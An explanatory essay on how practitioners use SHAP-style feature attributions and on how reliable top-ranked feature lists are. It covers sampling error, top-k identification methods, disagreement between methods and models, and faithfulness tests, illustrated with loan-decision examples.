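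The example in shapiq's *Getting Started* explains a house-price model with eight features, using a budget of 256 coalitions. The result is exact because eight features have only 256 coalitions. A user who copied that budget for a thirty-feature model would have to estimate 465 scores for single features and pairs from 256 outputs. For classifiers, shapiq also has a default that is easy to miss: it explains class 1, counting from zero. The meaning of a positive score for a lender's model therefore depends on whether the model codes repayment or default as 1.

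## What do practitioners use attributions for, and what do they need from the top of the list?

A model may have a thousand features, but most users see only the top-k features, the k features with the highest scores, where k is often three, five or ten. How people use this list determines which errors in it matter.

In a survey of researchers and practitioners, *Position* (2026) found that 70.6% used feature attribution, more than any other kind of explanation, and that they used 16 techniques between them. It also found that 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, so the true share who use feature attribution could be lower.

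Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers in 2020 for *Summarize with Caution* (2021), nine of whom had used SHAP. The developers used attributions to find faults in their models, check that the most important features were sensible, choose features for closer study, and tell other people what a model had learned.

Later interviews suggest similar uses. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed fifteen people who work on language applications such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. Their most common motive was to justify a model's outputs to somebody, and eleven thought their current methods were not good enough. Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*,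 interviewed fourteen practitioners at eleven companies, nine of them German. These practitioners used SHAP and LIME with technical colleagues but had no standard method for end users, and ten named communication with non-technical people as a difficulty.

### Watching data scientists read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed eleven data scientists at work. They planted faults in census data on income, using the kinds of faults that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For one fault, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless programmer might when filling in missing values. A model trained on these data learned that people aged 38 tend to earn a lot, and a plot of the scores for age had a spike at 38.

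Only four of the eleven noticed a problem. One of the others said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot was faithful to the model, which did treat 38 as special, but this reader mistook a fault in the data for a fact about income. Another planted fault was that education appeared twice, once in words and once as a number, which can split its importance between two bars. Three people noticed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

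Five of the eleven used SHAP, and six used the built-in plots of an additive model. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same two tools. About half saw explanations in which the feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. This group had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the others did, were about as willing to deploy the model, and seldom mentioned any suspicion. Across both tools, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a single-case chart represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. SHAP users read the charts less accurately than users of the additive model, so some of the misreading comes from SHAP's scores or plots, not only from hurried reading.

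A more recent study suggests that these problems persist. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched twelve expert and eleven novice data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger records. The novices built their whole understanding around the plots and treated them as ground truth. The experts began with their own hypotheses, used SHAP to check them, and often ignored it in favour of their own code.

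The novices studied every plot and the experts skimmed, but neither habit was clearly better. The novices answered 80.9% of the test questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. One novice still recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, when it showed the opposite. One expert could not tell whether a score of −0.86 was a slope, which it is not. Several experts also blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished the sources.

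The word "expert" needs some caution here, because Naqvi and colleagues classified people mainly by a test of AI literacy, and all 23 were between 21 and 30 years old. The Titanic dataset is also an easy case, because most people already know who was likely to get into a lifeboat. With an unfamiliar dataset, the experts would have had less prior knowledge to check the plots against.

Interviews alone would have missed most of these mistakes, since people who confidently misread a chart will report that they understand it. Interviews can reveal that a use or a complaint exists, but they are poor at showing how common it is, because the samples are small and consist of people who agreed to talk. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, and 14 expressed interest. Interviews also cannot establish that an attribution was faithful or that it improved anyone's decisions. Oliveira e Silva and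 colleagues found that explanations made fraud analysts more confident without improving their performance, and a satisfied analyst might have described that confidence as a benefit in an interview.

### Set, order, sign and size

A short list can contain the wrong features, put the right ones in the wrong order, get the direction of an effect wrong, or get its size wrong. The four main uses differ in how much each of these errors matters:

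| Use | Set | Order | Sign | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Essential, often beyond the top three | Matters little | Helpful | Roughly |
| Checking against domain knowledge | Essential | Matters little | Essential | Rarely matters |
| Choosing what to investigate | Should contain something worth checking | Matters if time is short | Helpful | Rarely matters |
| Giving someone a reason | Essential | Decides what gets left out | Essential | Matters if the person asks how much |

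A developer looking for a fault needs the suspicious feature to appear somewhere on the list. If snow helps drive a wolf classifier, it hardly matters whether it ranks second or fourth, because the developer will look at both. The length of the list does matter. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, and the head of a consulting firm told them that the most important features are usually "rather banal things". In his experience, novel findings, including things a business could influence, began with the fifth and sixth features, which a chart of the top three would have left out.

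People who check a model against their knowledge of a field often have firm views on whether raising a feature's value should raise or lower the output. A loan officer may not know whether debt should count for more than payment history, but she will expect both high debt and missed payments to count against an applicant. A head of machine learning told Hong and colleagues that many of her users' expectations could be written as rules of this kind. Her team built the rules into the model, so she could promise that a better grade average would never count against anyone. An attribution can't support such a promise, because raising the value of a feature with a positive score may still lower the output.

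A short list of top features is weak evidence that a model ignores something. If an auditor wants to confirm that age plays no part in a lender's decisions, its absence from the top five shows only that five other features had higher scores. Judging whether the listed features are sensible also requires knowledge of the field. Dhaini and colleagues describe how a language engineer may struggle to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts. Even if the highlighted words are exactly the ones the model relied on, the engineer may be unable to tell whether a doctor would find them sensible.

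Clinicians in intensive care mostly want help deciding what to look at next. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each alert, two explanation methods each listed three factors in order of contribution. For one patient, the first factor from one method was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the other method did not list that sign. For another patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

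The clinicians were not much troubled by these differences so long as the alert was right. Twelve of the fourteen said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh it with everything else they knew. A clinician who is going to examine the patient anyway can tolerate a list that is in the wrong order, or even includes some wrong features, if it points to something worth checking. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the exercise can't show how clinicians would respond to a false alarm with three convincing reasons. Twelve also said they trust an explanation more when it agrees with their own thinking, so they could trust a plausible list even if it isn't faithful to the model.

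They did insist on information they could use. Ten preferred physiological data, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure, to routine figures such as length of stay. One nurse pointed out that everybody knows longer stays bring more complications. A senior data scientist in healthcare had similarly told Hong and colleagues that a top-ten list doctors can't act on is "not very useful either". His team needed several discussions with doctors to settle which features to display.

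Faithfulness and usefulness conflict here. Length of stay may well have the highest score for a patient, and a list that leaves it out is no longer a list of the model's top features. The omission is harmless if the list is labelled as measurements to check, but a list labelled "why the alert went off" will misinform clinicians about the model, even if every remaining score is exact.

The most demanding use of attributions is giving reasons to somebody else. For the refused applicant in the first bar chart, the top three features by size alone are debt, the missed payment and income. A bank employee who read these out as the reasons for the refusal would tell her that her income had counted against her, when it had helped. The third reason is actually her short time in her job, which is fourth on the list. The lender therefore has to sort the features by sign before ranking them. If it then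 gives her only two reasons, the ranking determines which one is left out.

Practitioners at banks told Hong and colleagues that sales representatives are often more curious than customers about why a loan was refused. The representatives want to grant more loans, so they look for reasons that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. They can find candidate features in an attribution, but not how far any of them would have to change. Some organisations would rather not give complete reasons. One data scientist told Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues that detailed explanations of why an insurance claim looks fraudulent could help fraudsters avoid detection.

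Few of these uses need exact scores. *Position* and the interview studies contain little about precision, but *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) tested explanations of recommended machine settings on process-control experts. The experts consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and went straight to the recommendation. They preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and the final version omitted raw SHAP values because they were of so little help to people new to the method. For such readers, extra computing time spent on the third digit of a score would be wasted unless it changed which features made the list.

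### One ranking for the whole model

All ten developers in Okeson and colleagues' interviews used a global ranking, a single list of the features that matter most across all cases. SHAP's software makes one by averaging the sizes of the local scores over the $n$ cases in the training data:

$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i(x_j)\bigr|$$

The vertical bars remove the sign, which is necessary because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. As a result, readers can't use the ranking to check whether a feature tends to raise or lower predictions.

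The average also hides features that matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose a lender's model simply adds 20 percentage points to the predicted risk of default for anyone with a past bankruptcy, and 1% of applicants have one. If absent features take values from past applicants, the average applicant already carries 0.2 points of this risk. Those with a bankruptcy therefore score +19.8 and everyone else −0.2, and the average size is

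$$0.01 \times 19.8 + 0.99 \times 0.2 \approx 0.4$$

A feature that moves every applicant's risk up or down by half a point would rank higher, at 0.5, although it probably never decides a case. The bankruptcy may decide nearly every case in which it occurs. (These numbers are invented.)

Okeson and colleagues found similar patterns in a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average size, at 0.73, but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average size but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme values. An average can also hide that a model treats one group differently, for example by relying on some measurement only for older patients.

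No other single statistic solves the problem. The range would reveal the bankruptcy feature, whose range is 20, but one faulty record can inflate the range of any feature. Okeson and colleagues also tried a "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which is less sensitive to outliers. But it would be zero for the bankruptcy feature, since 99% of applicants have the same score. Counting how often a feature ranks in the top three shows how widely it matters but ignores the size of its scores.

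Okeson and colleagues tested whether several rankings would help by showing seven of the ten developers the usual ranking for a model, then all four rankings for the same model. Five of the seven looked for features whose position changed between rankings and tried to work out why. One developer traced the high rank of capital gains to outliers. Another examined blood pressure in a mortality model and found patients with diastolic readings below 20, which were almost certainly missing or mistyped values. All seven saw the usual ranking first, so they may have made some of these discoveries simply because they looked at the model a second time.

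The extra rankings also made people less sure of what the model had learned. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the developers had been describing whole models in terms of three to five features. The developers had been able to see plots of every individual score from the start, but these had not made them less confident. The main objection was the time the comparison takes. One developer said that people in industry are often in a hurry and might easily skip it. A quicker approach would be to sort features by the average size of their scores and by the range, and to open the detailed plots only for features whose rank differs greatly between the two lists.

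## Can the top-ranked features be trusted?

The top-ranked features can change even when the applicant and the decision stay the same. This can happen because the software draws a different random sample, or because the lender switches to another attribution method or replaces its model with an equally accurate one. Whether a longer computation would help depends on the cause.

### Close scores and small samples

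In the original loan example, permutation sampling can get only two results from a single order, because the 20-point joint effect goes to whichever of the missed payment and the high balance comes second:

| | Missed payment | Short tenure | High balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Estimate if the balance comes before the payment | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Estimate if the payment comes before the balance | 10 | 12 | 20 |

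Half of the time, the estimated ranking is the exact reverse of the true one. After ten orders, the high balance still outranks the short tenure 17% of the time and ties with it 21% of the time. After a hundred, it outranks the short tenure about 2% of the time.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, give a general formula. If feature $i$ has a higher true score than feature $j$, the chance that their estimates come out in the wrong order after $n$ rounds of sampling is about

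$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}\;\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation, within one round, of the difference between the two features' contributions. For the short tenure and the high balance, the gap is 2 and $\sigma_{ij}$ is 10, so a hundred orders give $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. If the gap were 0.2, the same reliability would take 10,000 orders. If the scores were equal, no amount of sampling would settle their order.

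Following each order with its reverse would remove the error in this example. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this works whenever no effect involves more than two features, and proves a similar result for KernelSHAP.

Texts have many more features, and their rankings can be very unstable. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a language model's predictions on 500 restaurant reviews, repeating each explanation with five random seeds. They compared the runs by rank correlation, where 1 means that two runs rank the words identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

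| Estimator | Rank correlation | Words shared by the top fives | Mean squared error | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 184 |

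With 25 samples, the scores from two runs were almost identical by mean squared error, but their top-five lists shared less than one word on average. With 200 samples, the error was much larger and the rankings were slightly more stable. A low average error does not guarantee a reliable list, because when all the scores are close to zero, tiny differences can change their order. Longer reviews had less stable rankings. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases can determine the prediction, and that a small sample of masks is likely to miss many of them.

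The proposed remedy is a network that outputs the attribution scores directly. It is about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples and always gives the same list of top-ranked features for the same review, though that list may be wrong.

The past cases that fill in for absent features are also sampled. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) held the model and the applicant fixed and drew a new set of 100 past cases for each of five runs. SHAP's tutorials commonly use sets of this size. In one example, a neural network confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk. One run's top three features were her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another's were her savings, checking account and credit history. Three of the four datasets had only eight or ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate every coalition, so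 the variation in its results on those datasets came from the choice of past cases.

Using more past cases reduces this error, but computing time rises in proportion. With 100 past cases, explaining 9,000 predictions took about a day on one graphics processor, or ten seconds each. Replacing the past cases with a few representative clusters made the runs agree more closely, but the scores could be far from those computed with the full data.

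### Searching only for the top k

Finding the few most important features does not require precise scores for all of them. If the lender wants only the single most important feature, it can stop sampling as soon as the missed payment is clearly ahead, even if the other two scores are still rough. Researchers call this problem top-k identification.

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, designed a method for lenders, who must give refused applicants the main reasons. It estimates every feature's score with a confidence interval and puts the $k$ highest on a provisional list. It then picks out the two features most likely to be on the wrong side of the cut: the listed feature $h$ whose interval reaches lowest, and the unlisted feature $\ell$ whose interval reaches highest. Sampling stops when

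$$\text{upper limit of } \ell - \text{lower limit of } h \le \varepsilon$$

Until then, the algorithm takes more samples for only these two features and repeats the comparison. The approach comes from the study of "multi-armed bandits", problems in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machines with as few pulls as possible.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every listed feature has a true score no more than $\varepsilon$ below the $k$-th highest. With $\varepsilon$ set to 2 points, a top-two list that wrongly contained the high balance instead of the short tenure would still count as correct. The guarantee does not cover the order of the list.

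Kariyappa and colleagues looked for the top four features behind refusals in four credit datasets, with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a one-in-a-million chance of failure. On a German dataset with 61 features, the average number of model runs fell from 397,607 to 27,982 when sampling no longer had to continue until every interval was narrow. The lower figure is still about thirteen times the number KernelSHAP would use by default in the *shap* package.

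Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, object that a list can meet SHAP@k's guarantee and still contain a wrong feature. Their methods are designed to find the exact top-k set, and optionally its order, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$. They test whether each listed feature really has a higher score than those below it.

Repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds would break the guarantee, because every extra attempt is another chance of a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP samples each feature separately. If it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, choosing the new sample size per feature by

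$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^{2}\bigl(s_i^2+s_j^2\bigr)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single contributions and $z$ is a cut-off from the normal distribution. For the short tenure and the high balance, with a 10% chance of error, this is $(1.645/2)^2 \times 100$, or about 68 samples.

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores from one sample, so re-estimating just two of them would mean starting again. SPRT-SHAP keeps all the samples and uses a stricter test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, that stays valid no matter how often the results are checked.

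Goldwasser and Hooker tested both algorithms on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases per dataset and 50 runs per case. When an algorithm finished within its budget, its error rate stayed within the limit. StableSHAP's error rate came close to the limit, while SPRT-SHAP made hardly any errors but often could not finish. With a 10% error limit, SPRT-SHAP failed to confirm the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets.

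The same tests can also check existing scores. On German credit data, with a 5% limit, Goldwasser and Hooker could not confirm even the first-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. The usual bar chart doesn't show this uncertainty, but a lender that knows about it can sample for longer or present the top features without an order.

Kolpaczki and colleagues make the comparison between features easier instead. The quantity $\sigma_{ij}$ in their formula satisfies

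$$\sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$$

The average error of the scores depends only on the separate variances, $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. The ranking also depends on the covariance, which is positive if the two features' errors tend to have the same sign. In the loan example, permutation sampling produces a negative covariance, which makes the ranking less reliable. Any order that overstates the missed payment by 10 points understates the high balance by 10, so the variance of the difference between their scores is 400.

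Comparable marginal contributions sampling draws one random coalition of features per round and measures every feature against it, adding the feature if it is absent and removing it if it is present. If the coalition contains both the missed payment and the high balance, both are credited with the full 20-point joint effect, and if it contains neither, neither is credited with any of it. The variance of each feature's estimate stays the same, but the variance of the difference between the two estimates falls to 133. Telling these two features apart therefore takes a third as many rounds, with about the same computation per round.

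In tests on real data, this method had almost the same average error as permutation sampling but was clearly better at finding the top features. It has no stopping guarantee of its own. With SHAP@k's stopping rule, it needed the fewest evaluations in nine of ten tasks, typically about a fifth fewer than SHAP@k with permutation sampling.

Obtaining these guarantees can take more evaluations than computing the scores exactly. One of the ten tasks explained film reviews with 14 features, which have 16,384 coalitions. Evaluating each coalition once would have given the exact scores, but the combined method used 568,261 evaluations on average, many of them repeats. With 20 features and about a million coalitions, it needed only 16,437. Top-k algorithms are therefore most useful when there are too many coalitions to evaluate and the scores near the cut-off are not too close.

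Even a correct list ranks features only by their separate scores. The missed payment and short tenure are the top two, but the missed payment and high balance together add more to the applicant's risk than those two do together.

### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different lists for the same model and applicant even without any sampling error. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement and turned the answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top-k features that two lists have in common:

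$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the features that are in the same position on both lists, and sign agreement only the shared features whose scores have the same sign. All three measures select the top k by size, ignoring the sign. Suppose two methods give these top threes for a refused applicant:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−) | Debt (−) |
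| 2 | Missed payment (−) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Income (+) | Missed payment (−) |

Feature agreement is 1, rank agreement is 1/3 and sign agreement is 2/3. The applicant would learn from one list that her income had helped her and from the other that it had hurt her.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on criminal-justice, credit, text and image data. They increased the sample sizes until the scores stopped changing much, and for the seven criminal-justice features they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions. The methods still disagreed. For a neural network trained on the criminal-justice data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs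 divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Some of these methods measure different things. Take the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and a case with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradients are 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.3 and 2, so $x_2$ ranks first. The gradient shows which feature would change the output most per unit, while integrated gradients shows which feature accounts for more of the present output. This fits the pattern Krishna and colleagues found in tabular data, where plain gradients agreed with smoothed gradients, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed.

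Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, but gradients multiplied by the input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

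Fourteen of the participants had run into such conflicts at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as how well a software package was documented, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Later work has tried to separate real conflicts from apparent ones. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's sampling error against a longer run. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. Comparisons between plain gradients and KernelSHAP fail the second check. The procedure is sensible for a developer, but an applicant who receives a single list would not know which question it answers.

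*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to two choices, how a method fills in absent features and how it treats interactions, and searches for groups of cases in which these choices make little difference. Among applicants who have never missed a payment, for example, the lender's model has no joint effect to divide between features. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data and treats agreement among them as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is some reassurance, but the methods are not independent, since TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, and KernelSHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial inputs that may be unrealistic.

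### When equally accurate models disagree

A lender usually trains several models and keeps one. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested whether this choice affects the explanation when it does not affect the decision. The study used 24 datasets and five kinds of model: logistic regression (a linear model), random forests and three forms of boosted trees. Training each kind three times per dataset gave 360 models. Average accuracy ranged from 79% for logistic regression to 83% for the best boosted trees.

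Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases on which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of them, and compared the SHAP feature rankings of every pair of models. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons and had none in common in 8.0%. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

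In census data on income, one boosted-tree model relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Among 200 people for whom the two models made the same prediction, the top three features differed for all but one. An auditor who saw only the boosted-tree model's top three features for each person might not think to ask about sex discrimination.

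Part of the gap between trees and linear models is expected, even with more training data, because a linear model has no interactions and must account for the same patterns with separate effects. But the study probably overstates how much of the gap comes from the models. It used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both on five datasets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. LIME's linear approximation may hide some real differences, so the true gap is uncertain. "The same prediction" also means only the same class, so one model might have predicted a 51% risk for an applicant and another 95%.

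In a further experiment, boosted-tree models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana concludes that the disagreement comes from the type of model, not from randomness in training. But boosted trees of this kind use no random sampling under their default settings, so changing the seed may have had no effect. Neural networks, whose training starts from random values, often disagreed with one another. The correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons between two networks, compared with 10.0% of comparisons between two tree models.

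Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some instability of this kind is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. They show that no ranking of features for a whole model can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next a model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it can stay the same for both only by leaving the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

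Whether such a change is an error depends on the question. If two models use different features, their explanations should differ, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that a good explanation should reveal these differences so that people can choose between the models. But if a bank presents its model's top three features as facts about borrowers, an equally accurate model might contradict those claims. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models.

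### What more computing can remove

More computation can remove sampling error. With enough coalitions and past cases, the scores for a given model and method converge, leaving only exact ties unresolved in the ranking. If two methods still disagree, more sampling will not reconcile them, and someone has to decide which question the explanation should answer.

More computing can show how much the choice of model affects an explanation, though it cannot make different models use the same features. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations from several models that make the same prediction. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana warns that these cut-offs may not apply in other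 settings.

Caraker and colleagues retrain the model at least 25 times and average the importance scores, treating two features as tied if the difference between their scores is small compared with how much that difference varies across the models. The averaged ranking is stable and useful to a researcher who wants to know which features the data support. However, a refused applicant cannot use it to learn which features mattered in the one model that assessed her.

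## How can one tell whether an attribution is faithful to the model?

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to check an attribution against, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and check whether the output changes as the scores imply. A few use artificial data, where the researcher wrote the rule that the model had to learn. Each test rests on an assumption about what the scores mean, and the same attribution can pass one test and fail another.

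### Taking features out and putting them back

A deletion test removes the features one at a time, highest score first, and records the output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with no features known and adds them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Jay DeYoung and others defined two related tests in 2020 for a short list $R$, such as the top-k features:

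$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = v(N) - v(R)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's output falls when the listed features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those features are kept, so lower is better, despite the name.

In the original loan example, the applicant's predicted risk is 52% and the base value is 10%. The three possible lists of two features give these results:

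| List | Risk without the list | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only the list | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, short tenure | 10% | 42 | 32% | 20 |
| Missed payment, high balance | 22% | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| High balance, short tenure | 20% | 32 | 22% | 30 |

The missed payment and short tenure have the highest Shapley values. Removing them lowers the model's output the most, by 42 points, compared with 30 for the missed payment and high balance, so comprehensiveness favours the pair chosen by Shapley value. But on their own they add only 22 points to the base value, while the missed payment and high balance add 30, so sufficiency favours the latter pair.

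The conflict comes from the 20-point joint effect of the missed payment and high balance. That effect vanishes as soon as the missed payment goes, so removing the balance as well costs nothing more, whereas removing the tenure costs another 12 points. When features come in from nothing, the joint effect appears only once both of its members are present. The deletion and insertion curves differ for the same reason:

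| Order | Risk during deletion | Risk during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, tenure, balance (Shapley) | 52, 22, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 32, 52 |
| Payment, balance, tenure | 52, 22, 22, 10 | 10, 20, 40, 52 |

Of the six possible orders, the Shapley order has the lowest deletion curve on average, and the order below it has the highest insertion curve.

In deletion and comprehensiveness tests, a feature matters if the prediction depends on having it, while in insertion and sufficiency tests, it matters if it supports the prediction without the other features. People ordinarily use "reason" in both senses, and the two coincide when features don't interact.

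All four tests also need a rule for filling in a missing feature, so their results depend on the choice of value function. In the earlier model, which uses only $x_1$ and where $x_2$ is an exact copy, removing $x_1$ under the marginal rule eliminates the whole prediction, while removing $x_2$ changes nothing. Under the conditional rule, removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other determines its value. A deletion test can't show which rule is right, since it has to use one of them. If the rule creates unrealistic inputs, the output may also fall for that reason rather than because the missing feature mattered.

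### Checking the sizes of the scores

The tests so far use only the order of the features or a list of them. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and others introduced in 2019, uses the numbers. For a test that removes a random set of features $D$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in D} \phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus D)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The sum is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the square bracket is the actual fall. A lower value is better. In the general version, the test can change features by any amount, and it multiplies each score by the size of the change. The test assumes that a feature's score measures how much the output will change when the feature does, and that these changes add up.

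The result depends on which sets of features the tester removes. In the loan example, removing one feature at a time lowers the risk by 30 points for the missed payment, 20 for the high balance and 12 for the short tenure. Scores of 30, 20 and 12 would therefore have an infidelity of zero in this test. The Shapley values of 20, 10 and 12 have an infidelity of 67 and rank the short tenure above the high balance. But the scores with zero infidelity add up to 62, 20 more than the 42 points to be explained, because they count the joint effect twice.

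Now suppose the test removes either one or two features, with all six choices equally likely, and the scores must add up to 42. The best scores are then exactly the Shapley values, 20, 10 and 12, because this is KernelSHAP's regression in another form. Whether Shapley values are the most faithful scores therefore depends on which version of infidelity the tester chooses.

Faithfulness correlation, a less strict test, removes random feature sets of a fixed size and measures only whether the model's output falls more when the scores predict a larger fall. The result would be the same if every score were twice as large as it should be.

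### Conflicting tests

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed how far such conflicts can go. They built a model with four on-off features, all switched on in the case to be explained, and compared three attributions of its output:

| Scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
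|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The model behaves reasonably, since switching a feature on never lowers its output. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use each attribution's top two features, and the infidelity test here removes one feature at a time.

Shanklin and colleagues disagree with researchers who have concluded from conflicts like this that the tests are too unreliable for real use. They rewrote eight published tests in a common form that specifies which altered inputs a test compares, which response it counts as good and how it combines the results. They found that the tests measure different quantities, so more careful measurement would not make them agree. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so it can only be judged against a definite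 claim. A list of features is not definite enough, because it could mean either that the prediction depended on these features or that they were enough to produce it. The tester has to decide which of these meanings the reader will take from the list.

US lenders must send refused applicants a notice giving the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value, calculated relative to an approved reference applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to the model's risk score, but only when both are present, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The two interacting factors get 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure is wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named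 factors, yet the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

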